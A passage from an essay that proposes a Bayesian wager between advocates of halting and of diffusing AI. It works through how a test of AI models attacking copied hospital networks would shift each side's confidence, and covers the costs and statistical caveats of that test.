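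The same calculation with a starting confidence of 10 percent gives the diffusion advocate's 26 percent. Bayes' rule then tells each of them how confident to be afterward:

| | Before the test | 20 or more networks fall | Fewer than 20 fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt advocate | 90% | 97% | 69% |
| Diffusion advocate | 10% | 31% | 3% |

Either result would narrow the gap between the two advocates' estimates from 80 points to about 67, a 17 percent reduction, and neither would change sides. If the test produced the same result three years in a row, and the years were independent, the advocate whose view the results contradicted would change sides. For example, three good results would lower the halt advocate's estimate from 90 percent to about 12 percent.

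The parties also agree on how each will respond to the first result. If 20 or more networks fall, the diffusion advocate will support a six-month delay before anyone releases the weights of a model better at attacking than the one tested. If fewer fall, the halt advocate will stop citing hospitals and utilities as a reason for a halt. They write down that the result has no bearing on biological weapons or on whether people can control superintelligent systems.

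Hospitals that volunteer are probably better run than those that don't, which would make attackers look weaker than they are. With only 40 networks, chance alone could shift the result by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The parties have to account for both problems when they agree on the 80 and 20 percent thresholds. At the $46 that AISI estimated for one run with GLM-5.2, all 400 attack attempts would cost $18,400, and most of the budget would go toward copying the networks.

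The two conditional probabilities would be the hardest terms to negotiate. The halt advocate might say that even if the claim is true, there is a 70 percent chance that fewer than 20 networks will fall, because the models of 2027 will still be too weak. If the diffusion advocate keeps to 80 percent for the same result if the claim is false, that result would lower the halt advocate's confidence in the claim only from 90 to 89 percent. In that case, the parties should choose a harder test or a later date before AISI copies any networks.
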